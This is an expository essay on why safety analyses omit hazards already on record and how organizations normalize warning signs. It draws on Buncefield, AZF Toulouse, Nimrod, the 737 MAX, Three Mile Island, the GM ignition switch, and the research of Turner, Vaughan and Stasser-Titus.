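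The violence of the explosion was harder to predict. In open, unobstructed space, a flame moves slowly through petrol vapour and creates a pressure of about 14 millibars, enough to break windows. Obstacles such as pipework stir up the vapour and speed up the flame. The Board doubted the relevance of three of the seven earlier incidents because the sites had probably contained enough obstacles to explain a strong blast. Buncefield had few obstacles, yet the pressure in the car parks reached an estimated 700 to 1,000 millibars. A method in current use would have predicted 20 to 50.

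Lord Newton, who chaired the inquiry, wrote in a note to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report* of August 2007 that industry and British specialists had at first thought the explosion unprecedented. Similar incidents abroad soon came to light, but apparently nobody had investigated them thoroughly. The specialists he had convened concluded that no hazard assessment of the depot would have anticipated so severe an explosion.

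The drifting cloud was an unknown known, but the violence of its explosion was closer to an unknown unknown. An analyst who had read every report on the earlier incidents would have added the cloud to the hazard list, probably with a flash fire as the expected result, which burns quickly and creates little pressure. Even that entry might have led to changes at the site, because the depot's fire pumphouse stood next to the tank. Vapour probably exploded inside the pumphouse early on, which left the whole depot without water for firefighting.

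One pattern in the old reports went unnoticed for longer. HSE's *Review of vapour cloud explosion incidents*, a joint project with American regulators after Buncefield, concluded that a high proportion of large vapour cloud explosions happen in still or nearly still air. It presented this as new, although published reports already showed that the air had been still or nearly still in all seven incidents on the Board's list.

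At Buncefield, knowledge of the hazard stopped at the third step, because the reports of earlier explosions apparently never reached the people who wrote and reviewed the depot's analysis. After the Buncefield disaster, vapour clouds exploded at two more fuel depots within a week of each other in October 2009, one in Puerto Rico and one in Jaipur, India, where 11 people died.

The analysts at the AZF plant in Toulouse had a longer record to draw on. The plant made fertilizer and industrial ammonium nitrate about three kilometres from the city centre. On September 21, 2001, between 20 and 120 tons of nitrate detonated in a storage shed, killing about 30 people and damaging more than 25,000 homes. According to the French Ministry of Sustainable Development's *Explosion in the AZF fertilizer plant* (2013), the operator had produced hazard studies since 1982 and updated them every five years,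 most recently in 2001. The studies covered dozens of scenarios, but the analysts disregarded a detonation of ammonium nitrate "based on the available feedback", meaning past experience. They assumed that the worst case for the nitrate was a fire, and based the worst case for the whole site on leaks of ammonia and chlorine.

Several major explosions were already on record. At Oppau, Germany, in 1921, workers used explosives to loosen a mass of fertilizer, and it exploded, killing about 450 people. In 1947 ammonium nitrate exploded on burning ships at Texas City, killing hundreds, and at Brest, killing 29. In 1954 an Italian cargo ship full of ammonium nitrate exploded in the Red Sea after the crew had left. According to Paltrinieri, the industry thought these cases no longer applied because the nitrate had been confined, as in a ship's hold, or contaminated, and producers had since introduced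 better quality standards and anti-caking additives. People came to believe that clean nitrate stored loose in a shed was very unlikely to explode. They took almost fifty years without a major explosion as proof that the risk was under control.

This may have been a fair judgement about nitrate in good condition, but since 1981 Shed 221, where the explosion occurred, had held nitrate with the wrong grain size or chemical composition that was waiting to be recycled. The Loss Prevention Bulletin, a chemical engineering journal, reports that the plant's safety report left out this store because the Seveso rules did not cover off-specification nitrate, and that the people who wrote it had not recognized how much more sensitive the material was. The operator was able to study a nitrate store, since it had written a hazard study of another one on the site in 1990. Le Déaut (2002), in *Rapport fait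 au nom de la commission d'enquête sur la sûreté*, the report of a French parliamentary inquiry, blamed a loss of memory that had made the risk seem ordinary.

The cause of the nitrate detonation is still disputed. One theory is that workers mistakenly brought in a chlorine compound from another part of the site. In October 2017 an appeal court gave the former plant director a suspended prison sentence and fined the company €225,000, but the company's lawyers still contested the outcome (Dechy, Gyenes and Merad, 2018, *A review on Toulouse accident trials*). The dispute matters less to a risk analyst than to a court, because the hazard studies did not account for a detonation from any cause.

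Toulouse therefore provides two cases. The general risk of ammonium nitrate detonating is a case in the broad sense, since the analysts knew of it and set it aside, a failure at the fourth step. The rejected nitrate in Shed 221 is a case in the strict sense, because specialists had long warned that ammonium nitrate reacts dangerously to abnormal storage, but nobody applied that warning to the shed where the plant kept it.

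Even a careful analyst could have left either gap. Paltrinieri applied MIMAH, a systematic method from a European research project, to both sites. MIMAH produces a generic bow-tie diagram from the type of equipment and the substance. The diagrams did not properly capture either accident, so he had to add the missing branches by hand. *DyPASI Methodology* (Paltrinieri, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2013) later gave a procedure for drawing such branches from accident records.

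### Hazards left open in the log

The safety case for the Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft did include the kind of fire that destroyed Nimrod XV230 on a mission over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006. The aircraft caught fire minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Haddon-Cave (2017) attributed the fire to leaking fuel ignited by an exposed hot pipe in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

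The pipe, called the cross-feed duct, carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. A brief by the Society of Petroleum Engineers says the duct ran through the bottom of a bay where fuel could collect, close to densely packed fuel pipes with many couplings that could leak. The equipment the RAF added for refuelling in the air increased the risk of leaks.

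Between 2001 and 2005 the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the Nimrod drew up a safety case for it, with the defence research company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had been flying for 30 years, so the work became a box-ticking exercise. BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", according to his summary, excerpted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. These included hazard H73, a fire from the cross-feed duct and the cooling system attached to it, which BAE's analysts had not properly assessed.

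The unfinished entries did not delay the safety case. According to the Review, BAE's representatives presented the work to their customer at a meeting that began on August 31, 2004, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards they had left open. QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE's reports. The Ministry's team then went through the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

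Crews and engineers already had reason to worry about both parts of H73, the hazard log entry that combined fuel and hot air. FlightGlobal's *Nimrod fuel system flaw had been known for 20 years* dates the warnings about the fuel system to the 1980s. In November 2004, less than three months after the meeting and before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct attached to the cross-feed system burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", but the RAF and its contractors treated the leaks and the burst duct as separate incidents, each with its own repair, and nobody used them to re-examine H73.

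Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the Ministry's team, told the inquest that the Nimrod would not have passed as safe if his team had known then what it knew later. The remark comes from a BBC report copied into an online forum thread, *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. It is only partly convincing, because H73 was in the log and Baber's team had rated it. The team lacked an assessment of how likely a leak was and how close the fuel could come to the duct. The Nimrod is a broad case of an unknown known. BAE recorded the hazard at the fourth step but left the entry unfinished, and the process failed at the fifth, when the Ministry gave a reassuring label to a fire hazard that had not been assessed.

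### An assumption that a test had contradicted

Boeing's analysts also listed and rated the hazard that led to the loss of two 737 MAX airliners, but they misjudged how long a pilot would take to respond. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A program called MCAS, which used one sensor at a time, repeatedly tilted the tailplane to push the nose down, and the pilots could not regain control.

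The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets design requirements for a system according to how bad its failure would be. A "major" failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure must be extremely improbable, about once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major because it assumed, as federal guidance allowed, that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within about four seconds. That rating allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor.

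In its September 2020 final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, the US House Transportation Committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control system, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's engineers repeated this finding in internal documents as late as June 2018. Four Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorized to check the company's work on its behalf knew about the finding but did not tell the agency. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer also asked colleagues whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

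After the 2012 test, Boeing had a recorded reason to think that the rating depended on who was flying, although the test did not predict the accidents in detail. The version of MCAS in that test acted only at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tailplane about four times as far, and this later version pushed the two aircraft down shortly after take-off. The pilot who took ten seconds to react may also have been unusually slow, since the same internal documents gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds. But a typical reaction time is a poor basis for rating a failure that kills everyone when the pilot is slow, and airlines have slow pilots too. The committee accepted that no rule obliged Boeing to pass on the test result, but thought its silence inexcusable.

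The hazard is a broad case because Boeing listed it but rated it too low. The test result is a strict case as far as the FAA is concerned. It got no further than the fourth step, where Boeing's analysts kept it in their working papers but left it out of the safety assessment.

### A near miss at another plant

The hazard behind the Three Mile Island accident was already known from a near-accident elsewhere. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open in Unit 2 of the Pennsylvania nuclear power station. The valve was on the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. As water escaped, steam formed in the reactor and pushed water up into the pressurizer. The operators saw the level there rise, thought the system was too full, and cut back the emergency cooling water. About half of the reactor core melted.

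The same thing had begun to happen on September 24, 1977, at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox. The relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut the emergency cooling. But the plant was running at only 9 percent of full power, and somebody closed a second valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was not damaged.

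A presidential commission led by John Kemeny traced how Babcock and Wilcox handled the news of this event. Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, wrote to colleagues in February 1978 that if the event had occurred at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. He proposed instructions telling operators when they could safely reduce the cooling water. Colleagues in the department that served the power companies worried that the instructions could lead operators to fill the system completely, which was also dangerous. In August 1978 they asked a third department to settle the question, but it was still unsettled the following March. Babcock and Wilcox sent the power companies no new instructions before the accident.

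An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had also analysed how the pressurizer level could mislead operators, and had sent his work to Babcock and Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An official at the Commission had raised a similar point in January 1978. The power companies heard from neither of them. The relief valve was also a known weakness, having stuck open nine times at Babcock and Wilcox plants before 1979.

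The analyses that supported the plant's licence contained little about this kind of accident. The Kemeny Commission criticized regulators and industry for concentrating on the sudden break of a large pipe, which automatic systems would handle with little help. In a small, slow leak, operators have time to intervene and make matters worse. The sequence that ruined Unit 2 was therefore missing from the analysis, which makes this a strict case. The knowledge stopped at different steps in the two companies. Dunn was a safety analyst at Babcock and Wilcox, so there it passed the first three steps and failed at the fourth. For the company that ran Three Mile Island, it failed at the third, because Dunn's memo was internal to another firm and the company could not have seen it. By the definition used here, the hazard was an unknown known for the manufacturer but hardly for the plant's owner.

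| Case | What the analysis contained | What somebody had already recorded | Where it stopped | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buncefield: cloud from an overfilled tank | Pool fire; a cloud only at the loading gantry | Seven similar incidents, 1962 to 1999 | Third step | Strict |
| Toulouse: nitrate detonating | A nitrate fire, with detonation set aside | Explosions in 1921, 1947 and 1954 | Fourth step | Broad |
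| Toulouse: rejected nitrate in Shed 221 | Nothing | Warnings about abnormal storage | Third step | Strict |
| Nimrod: fire from the hot duct | Hazard H73, "Open" and "Unclassified", then "Tolerable" | Fuel leaks over many years; a burst duct in November 2004 | Fourth and fifth steps | Broad |
| 737 MAX: unwanted MCAS activation | A "major" rating and a four-second response | A response of over ten seconds in 2012 | Fourth step | Broad; strict for the test result |
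| Three Mile Island: stuck valve and reduced cooling | Mainly large pipe breaks | Davis-Besse in 1977; Dunn's memo in 1978 | Fourth step at the manufacturer, third for the owner | Strict |

### Studying only accidents

Like Choo's examples, these cases cannot show how often safety analyses omit recorded hazards, or which step fails most often. Investigators searched these organizations' files because something had already gone wrong, and no commission investigated the omissions that did no harm.

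Two of the cases hint at how many analyses may have left out a known hazard without a disaster following. Fuel depots like Buncefield commonly assumed that a pool fire was the worst case, and nearly all of them went on storing petrol without a vapour cloud explosion. H73 was one of many open hazards in the Nimrod's log, and no other entry destroyed an aircraft. An open entry or a missing scenario may therefore be quite ordinary, and on its own a poor predictor of disaster. Omissions could also matter more than inquiries suggest, because inquiries never examine the analysts who read an old accident report, added a line to their list and prevented an explosion.

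To estimate how often safety analyses leave out known hazards, a researcher would have to choose the analyses without regard to what happened afterwards. The researcher could take the safety reports of fifty oil depots as they stood in 2004, list the kinds of accident then on record, and count how many each report left out. Comparing depots that later had accidents with depots that did not would show whether the omissions mattered. Paltrinieri's trial of MIMAH can't provide such an estimate, because he ran it on two sites that he already knew had exploded.

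## How does knowledge stay split between groups?

Specialists knew long before 2001 that ammonium nitrate reacts dangerously to abnormal storage, and staff at the Toulouse plant knew that Shed 221 held rejected nitrate. The two facts were not put together, although nobody had hidden either one. The British sociologist Barry Turner wrote about failures of this kind in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), after studying the official inquiries into British accidents and disasters over an eleven-year period.

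### Information in different hands

Turner concluded that a disaster usually begins to develop years before the event that sets it off. At first, people share beliefs about the hazards around them and take precautions they consider adequate. During what he called the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but people overlook them, misread them or come to see them as ordinary. Then something, such as a spark or a wrongly set valve, brings the faults together. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, dates the study of systemic failures in organizations from Turner's book.

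Turner also called the split itself a "variable disjunction of information". Several parties deal with the same problem, but each has different information and so a different picture of it. Suppose the fitter at the imaginary petrol depot knows the gauge sticks, the pipeline controller knows that petrol will arrive faster than usual, and the manager knows that one man will be alone on the night shift. Each has an accurate picture, but none of them foresees the tank overflowing.

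Turner's widow, writing in Management Issues, quotes his view that such splits are likely when a problem has vague goals and people have no routine for solving it. Staff at the depot, for example, have a form, a budget and an assigned person for replacing a worn pump, but no form for reporting a worry that a sticking gauge, a fast delivery and a short-staffed night shift might coincide.

People can specialize only because they don't have to follow each other's work, and most of what the fitter knows is of no use to the controller, so telling each other everything is not a good solution. Turner claimed only that in most catastrophes "some forewarning is available potentially, and some avoiding action is possible notionally", in a passage quoted on the blog Leadership Reverie (2022). When different people hold different pieces of a warning, it is available to the organization in principle,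 but no single person has a warning to act on.

### Structural secrecy

In *System Effects*, Vaughan asked why nobody responsible for safety had stopped the flights before both shuttle accidents, when everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring erosion and the falling foam. She concluded that the organization's structure, and its members' dependence on one another for information, obscured how serious the problems were. She called this structural secrecy.

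Specialization is one reason knowledge stays split between groups. Engineers who work on a single component learn its quirks and develop their own vocabulary, so outsiders can't easily tell whether an odd result is alarming or routine. NASA tried to counter this by putting engineers with different training in each work group so that they would challenge one another, but people outside the group still had to rely on its interpretation of the results.

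Summaries can also keep knowledge split between groups. Suppose tests at the depot show that the high-level switch worked 19 times out of 20 and failed on the coldest morning. The engineer's report includes the temperature. The manager's monthly report gives a success rate of 95 percent, and the director's chart shows a green square. All three versions are true, but the director has no reason to ask about the weather. The shuttle's booster managers lost their warning about cold in much the same way when they cut an 18-page briefing to one chart.

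People who can't check another unit's work also rely on signs that somebody else has checked it, such as a signature, a rating or an item marked "closed". NASA's Flight Readiness Review was adversarial and open to all, but senior administrators and specialists from other projects could base their challenges only on the project group's own analysis. Each level's conclusions became the evidence for the next, so all four levels of review could rest on a single judgement. NASA's safety office couldn't run its own tests, and safety staff heard of a problem only if engineers had already classed it as serious. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected only at long intervals.

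Vaughan rejects the idea that groups at NASA were guarding information. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her book for people who work on patient safety, can give that impression because it attributes the accident partly to a tendency toward secrecy within silos. Vaughan argues that the presidential commission on Challenger blamed middle managers for not reporting upward when it should have blamed the hierarchy too, and that NASA moved or retired those managers and then lost Columbia through the same pattern 17 years later.

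Vaughan gives a strong explanation of why nobody caught the omissions, but a weaker one of why they happened. Lawrence Mulloy broke a rule when he didn't tell his superiors about the launch constraint on the boosters, and another manager in his place might have followed it. Columbia is also an imperfect test of structural reform because, as Vaughan points out, NASA never gave its new central safety office the direct authority the Challenger commission had called for.

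### What a hazard workshop hears

Many companies try to pool what people know about hazards in a workshop, where operators, engineers and a facilitator spend hours or days listing what could go wrong. The social psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus devised a simple model, collective information sampling, for estimating what such a group is likely to hear.

Suppose each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability p. Each of them then keeps quiet with probability 1 − p. If n people know the fact and they speak up independently, all of them keep quiet with probability (1 − p)^n, so the group hears the fact with probability

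1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each of the eight people in a workshop independently has a probability p = 0.3 of mentioning a hazard they know about. A hazard that only one of them knows about comes up 30 percent of the time. If all eight know about it, the chance that nobody mentions it is 0.7^8, or about 0.06, so it comes up about 94 percent of the time. A hazard that only the night operator knows about won't come up if the night operator isn't at the workshop.

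| Members who know the hazard | Chance it comes up if p = 0.3 | Chance it comes up if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 51% | 84% |
| 4 | 76% | 97% |
| 8 | 94% | 99.9% |

The workshop is therefore best at collecting hazards that everyone present already knows, which is where it is least needed. If each of the eight also knows one hazard that nobody else does, the group will hear 2.4 of those eight hazards on average, and the chance that it hears all of them is about one in 15,000. Getting people to speak more freely helps most with these private hazards, because doubling p doubles the chance that each one comes up but hardly changes the chance for a hazard that everybody knows.

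A workshop is less likely to identify a hazard when different people hold the two facts needed to recognize it. One member may know that a switch can slip, and another may know what loses power when it does. If each fact has an independent 30 percent chance of coming up, both will come up in only 9 percent of workshops, and someone still has to connect them.

Stasser and Titus's formula gives everyone the same p for every fact, although a confident engineer talks more than a new technician, and people mention some kinds of fact more readily than others. It also assumes that people speak up independently. In a real meeting, one remark reminds somebody of another, which makes private facts more likely to come up. But eight people may all think a hazard too obvious to mention, and then the true figure could be far below 94 percent. The formula also holds p constant as the group grows, although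 each person has less time to speak in a larger meeting, and it treats a single mention as enough. The value 0.3 is only an illustration. Nobody has measured p for hazard workshops in general, and it surely differs from one to the next.

### Experiments with split information

In *Pooling of unshared information in group decision making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had read the full descriptions, most groups picked the candidate with the best record. In other groups, the experimenters divided that candidate's good points among the members and gave everyone the same good points about a rival. Most of these groups chose someone else, although each group's members together had all the facts. Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile, because members can see the best option only when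 they combine what they know.

A smaller example shows why the task is hard. Four people choose between two sites. Site A has four advantages, and each person knows a different one. Site B has two advantages, and everyone knows both. Each person therefore arrives preferring B. If each person independently mentions each fact they know with probability 0.3, the group will hear on average 1.2 of A's four advantages and 1.5 of B's two, so B still looks better after an honest discussion.

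In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod published a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies from the previous 25 years. Groups mentioned far more of the facts that all members had than of the facts that only one member had. Groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that discussed more of their unshared facts tended to make better decisions.

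But bringing out the facts is not always enough. Later experiments gave people working alone all the information that a group discussion would have supplied. Many kept their initial preference because they judged the new facts by whether they fitted it. The experimenters estimated that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason even if the members exchanged everything and coordinated perfectly. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) therefore treats discussing information and processing it as separate problems, and examines how intensively and with how much bias a group does each. The sampling formula covers only whether a fact comes up in discussion.

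A hazard workshop may share knowledge better than the groups in these experiments, at least until its members start rating the hazards and have to agree. Most of the participants in the laboratory were students who hardly knew each other and had no reason to think that one of them had special knowledge. A company invites an electrical engineer to a workshop because she knows things the others don't, and a good facilitator will ask her about them. A workshop also starts by listing hazards, and people can add one to the list without giving up an earlier preference.

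Other differences make the real task harder. The students had just read their facts and knew that they bore on the choice, whereas an operator may never have thought of a sticking gauge as a safety matter. The experimenters also made sure that the group as a whole had everything it needed. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, warns that laboratory groups have generally had more information than real ones, so the results may not carry over. The experiments are good evidence that discussion favours what everyone already knows, but they can't show how often a workshop misses a hazard, and they don't cover knowledge held by people who weren't invited.

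### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors (GM) began selling cars with a defective ignition switch in 2002 and recalled them in 2014. The company acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have kept the airbags from inflating, and Automotive Fleet reported in 2015 that the switches had been tied to 124 deaths. GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long, and his firm interviewed more than 230 witnesses. The firm later represented GM in its settlement with prosecutors, so his account is worth reading beside the statement of facts that GM admitted in that settlement, which is attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015).

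An ignition key has a Run position for driving and an Accessory position for using the radio while parked. In 2001 GM specified that turning the key from Run to Accessory should take a torque of at least 15 newton-centimetres, roughly the twist from a 1.5-kilogram weight hung one centimetre from the pivot. The supplier's early switches repeatedly failed to meet this requirement. Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer responsible for the switch, approved it anyway, because a stronger spring mechanism might have caused electrical problems in the switch and delayed production. GM put the switch in the Saturn Ion and then in the Chevrolet Cobalt.

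Drivers soon found that a brush of the knee could turn the key while the car was moving. This shut off the engine, the power steering, the power brakes, and the module that fires the airbags. Some GM employees had understood by 2001 that the airbags would not work with the key in Accessory. But the engineers who investigated the stalling in 2004 and 2005 did not know this, according to *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (Valukas, 2014).

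GM staff thought that a driver could still steer a stalled car to the side of the road, so they treated the faulty ignition switch as an annoyance for customers and compared the cost of fixing it with the benefit. GM closed its first engineering inquiry in March 2005 because no solution made "an acceptable business case", and also turned down a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance objected that losing power steering and power brakes was dangerous enough to justify a repair at any cost. He wasn't thinking of the airbags either, and his colleagues overruled him.

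GM had a committee that should have made the connection. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) explains that the Vehicle and Process Integration Review brought together engineers who worked on different parts of the car so that they could recognize when a fault in one part affected another. When it met on March 1, 2005, the engineers proposed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. In terms of the sampling model, either nobody at the meeting knew about the airbags or someone did and kept quiet, and Valukas's account does not settle which. In either case, the engineers had framed the problem as one of customer complaints and repair costs, which would have lowered p because nobody had much reason to bring up crashes.

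In a February 2005 notice, GM warned dealers that the ignition switch could cause a loss of electrical systems. The airbag module is one of those systems, so GM had already recorded the link between the switch and the airbags in general terms. But nobody seems to have asked which systems the warning covered.

People outside GM were the first to connect the ignition switch to the airbag failures. In October 2006, two teenagers died in Wisconsin in a Cobalt whose airbags had not inflated. Keith Young, a state trooper, found the key in Accessory, searched government records for similar complaints and came across GM's own bulletin about the switch, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). In February 2007 he wrote that the position of the switch had kept the airbags from working, and researchers at Indiana University reached the same conclusion in April.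 GM had an electronic copy of Young's report in its files that year, but no engineer investigating the switches recalled seeing it before 2014.

Similarly, the federal safety regulator had Young's report and had commissioned the Indiana study but did not explore the link between the switch and the airbags, according to the congressional staff findings in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US House of Representatives Energy and Commerce Committee review* (2014).

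The hazard met the definition of an unknown known from February 2007, when Young's report put it in writing in GM's own files. Before then, some people at GM knew that the key slipped and others knew that the airbags worked only with the key in Run, but the published record contains no statement of the combined hazard. GM had a reason to look for the report by May 2007, when its product investigators put the Cobalt's airbag failures on the agenda of their first review stage for recalls. This is a strict case, in which the knowledge did not get past the third step, from the report to the analysts.

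One engineer spent the following years collecting Cobalt crashes in which the airbags had failed. He noticed failures in model years 2005 to 2007 but apparently not in later ones, which made no sense to investigators who believed that every Cobalt had the same switch. DeGiorgio had approved a stronger switch in April 2006 without changing the part number, and later denied having made any relevant change. This part of the split was blameworthy, and GM had also deliberately kept the word "stall" out of a bulletin to dealers to avoid the regulator's attention. But DeGiorgio's decision alone could not have kept the change hidden, because other engineers knew of it and someone had noted it in March 2007 in the file of an unrelated inquiry into the Ion.

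GM connected the evidence in the spring of 2012, almost by accident and without any new theory or laboratory work. Its investigators suspected an electrical fault and went to a salvage yard to examine some wrecked Cobalts. One of them noticed how easily a key turned, so the group sent a colleague to a bait and tackle shop for scales for weighing fish, which they could use to measure the force needed to turn it. An electrical engineer in the group then searched GM's records and found the old complaints and the dealer bulletin. The next day he told his boss that the switch was probably the reason the airbags had failed.

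Split knowledge seems to explain only part of the long delay. Valukas thought that GM's engineers argued about cost because they didn't understand that the fault was a safety defect. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, replied that he had left out evidence that senior managers regarded stalling itself as a safety defect. GM's conduct lends some support to the critics. In March 2010 it recalled Cobalts for an unrelated power steering fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was a safety defect in itself. By that standard the ignition switch, which could also cut the power steering, needed a recall even if nobody had thought of the airbags. Ignorance of the airbag link explains why the engineers underestimated the danger, but not why they thought a car that stalled in traffic was safe.

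Split knowledge explains even less of the delay after the spring of 2012, when staff in engineering and the legal department knew about both the switch and the airbags. That July, a newly hired GM lawyer asked at a meeting why the company had not recalled the Cobalt. Colleagues answered that the engineers were working on a solution, and the lawyer concluded that the legal department had done all it could. GM announced the recall in February 2014.

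## How does a warning sign come to be accepted as normal?

GM's engineers knew from 2004 that a brush of the knee could stall a Cobalt, but they kept treating the stalls as a nuisance rather than a danger. Diane Vaughan's theory of how people can disregard a warning sign for years is the normalization of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to accept as normal a result that its own standards first counted as a fault.

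Many people now use "normalization of deviance" to mean rule-breaking that becomes a habit. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* uses it roughly this way, for departures from safety protocols that become ingrained in an organization. In Vaughan's own account, the deviation was in the booster hardware, which did not perform as predicted. The engineers analysed the evidence and reinterpreted it as acceptable. They wrote their decisions down and presented them for review, unlike a night shift that disables a switch and keeps quiet about it.

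### One small step at a time

Vaughan's history of the booster seals can be laid out as a cycle:

1. An anomaly appears.
2. Engineers compare it with the rules and find that it breaks one, or that no rule covers it.
3. They look for an explanation and usually find one.
4. They accept the anomaly up to some limit.
5. They judge the next anomaly against that limit instead of the original rule.

Suppose the level gauge at the imaginary petrol depot should never stick. One night it sticks for 4 minutes. The fitter finds grit in it and cleans it, and the next deliveries go well. The engineers decide that the depot can tolerate a gauge that sticks occasionally. To be careful, they set a limit of 6 minutes, which is 1.5 times the longest it has stuck so far. Over the next two years the gauge sticks three more times, and each time they apply the same rule.

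| Gauge sticks for | Standard at the time | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | It should never stick | 6 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 9 minutes | 9 minutes | 13.5 minutes |
| 13.5 minutes | 13.5 minutes | About 20 minutes |

If the tank overflows when the gauge sticks for 18 minutes, the depot's limit now permits an overflow. After the first night, the gauge never stuck for longer than the limit, and the engineers always used the same margin. But they based each limit on the previous incident, not on how long the tank takes to overflow.

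Vaughan thinks the critical decision at NASA was the first one, in 1981. The engineers had expected no damage to the O-rings, found some, and judged it acceptable. They believed they had found the cause and fixed it, and the next flight had no O-ring damage. Later analyses built on that decision with increasingly sophisticated tests, while the engineers accepted more and more damage. Each decision seemed correct and routine at the time, and the trend became obvious only afterwards.

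The engineers had good reasons to think this way. Nobody had built anything like the shuttle before, so they expected anomalies on every part of it. At first they had no rules for how it should behave in flight, and they wrote and corrected their standards one launch at a time. If they had stopped for every surprise, the shuttle would hardly have flown. They were also under pressure to keep to the schedule, since NASA had won funding by convincing Congress that frequent flights would make the shuttle pay for itself. According to Vaughan, NASA would not consider a delay unless the data clearly showed a serious threat.

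Vaughan compares NASA with American air traffic control, which was also short of money but mostly stayed safe. Air traffic controllers handle standardized aircraft, and they have to settle disagreements at once because the planes keep moving. They belong to a union and argue openly with managers. The two organizations differ in so many ways that the comparison can't show which difference mattered, but it suggests that tight budgets alone don't make normalization inevitable.

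Once a group has accepted an anomaly, recording it can make staff less likely to report it. The depot's hazard log now has a line for the sticking gauge, with a limit and a signature. An operator who sees the gauge stick for 12 minutes has nothing to report, because 12 minutes is within the limit. The hazard is an unknown known in the broad sense. Knowledge of it first stopped at the fifth step, when managers weighed the hazard and accepted it. Their decision then weakens the first two steps, because staff stop noticing the anomaly and reporting it. NASA similarly came to treat falling foam as a maintenance problem, and the RAF repaired the Nimrod's fuel leaks one at a time.

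### How people judge a lucky escape

The cycle depends on a run of good outcomes, some of which are good only by luck. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested what people conclude from a near miss, in which chance helps to avert a failure. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or a failure. Their ratings were similar for the success and the near miss, but significantly different for the failure. In effect, they gave the manager credit for good luck, and the NASA staff did so too.

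A second set of experiments looked at people's own choices. In one, Dillon and Tinsley had students plan a vehicle's daily operations using estimates of wheel damage. All the students saw data about failures, but only one group also read about near misses. That group tended to choose a riskier option because the situation felt less dangerous to them. Someone who has learned from near misses that a danger is small should give a lower probability of failure. These students seem to have taken more risk without lowering their estimate much, so Dillon and Tinsley doubted that they were simply updating their beliefs on the evidence.

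In these experiments, individuals judged invented situations, whereas the booster engineers worked as a group for years on real hardware, with test data and formal reviews. The experiments therefore support one step in Vaughan's cycle, that a lucky outcome reassures people, but they don't test the rest of her theory.

How people describe a near miss also affects the response. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios that included a hurricane and an oil rig threatened by a storm. Sandman (2014), an adviser on risk communication, summarizes the findings. People took substantially fewer precautions when their information about a near miss stressed that the defences had worked. When it stressed that only luck had prevented a disaster, they took about as many precautions as people who had heard of no near miss.

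Other researchers have found similar behaviour, but not in every setting. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, attributes the riskier choices after near misses to base-rate neglect, or giving too little weight to how often such situations end badly. He argues that concentrating on the details of the case at hand makes this worse. Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, found that near losses changed the supply of and demand for insurance when people were unsure what others would do, but did not change individuals' own evaluations.

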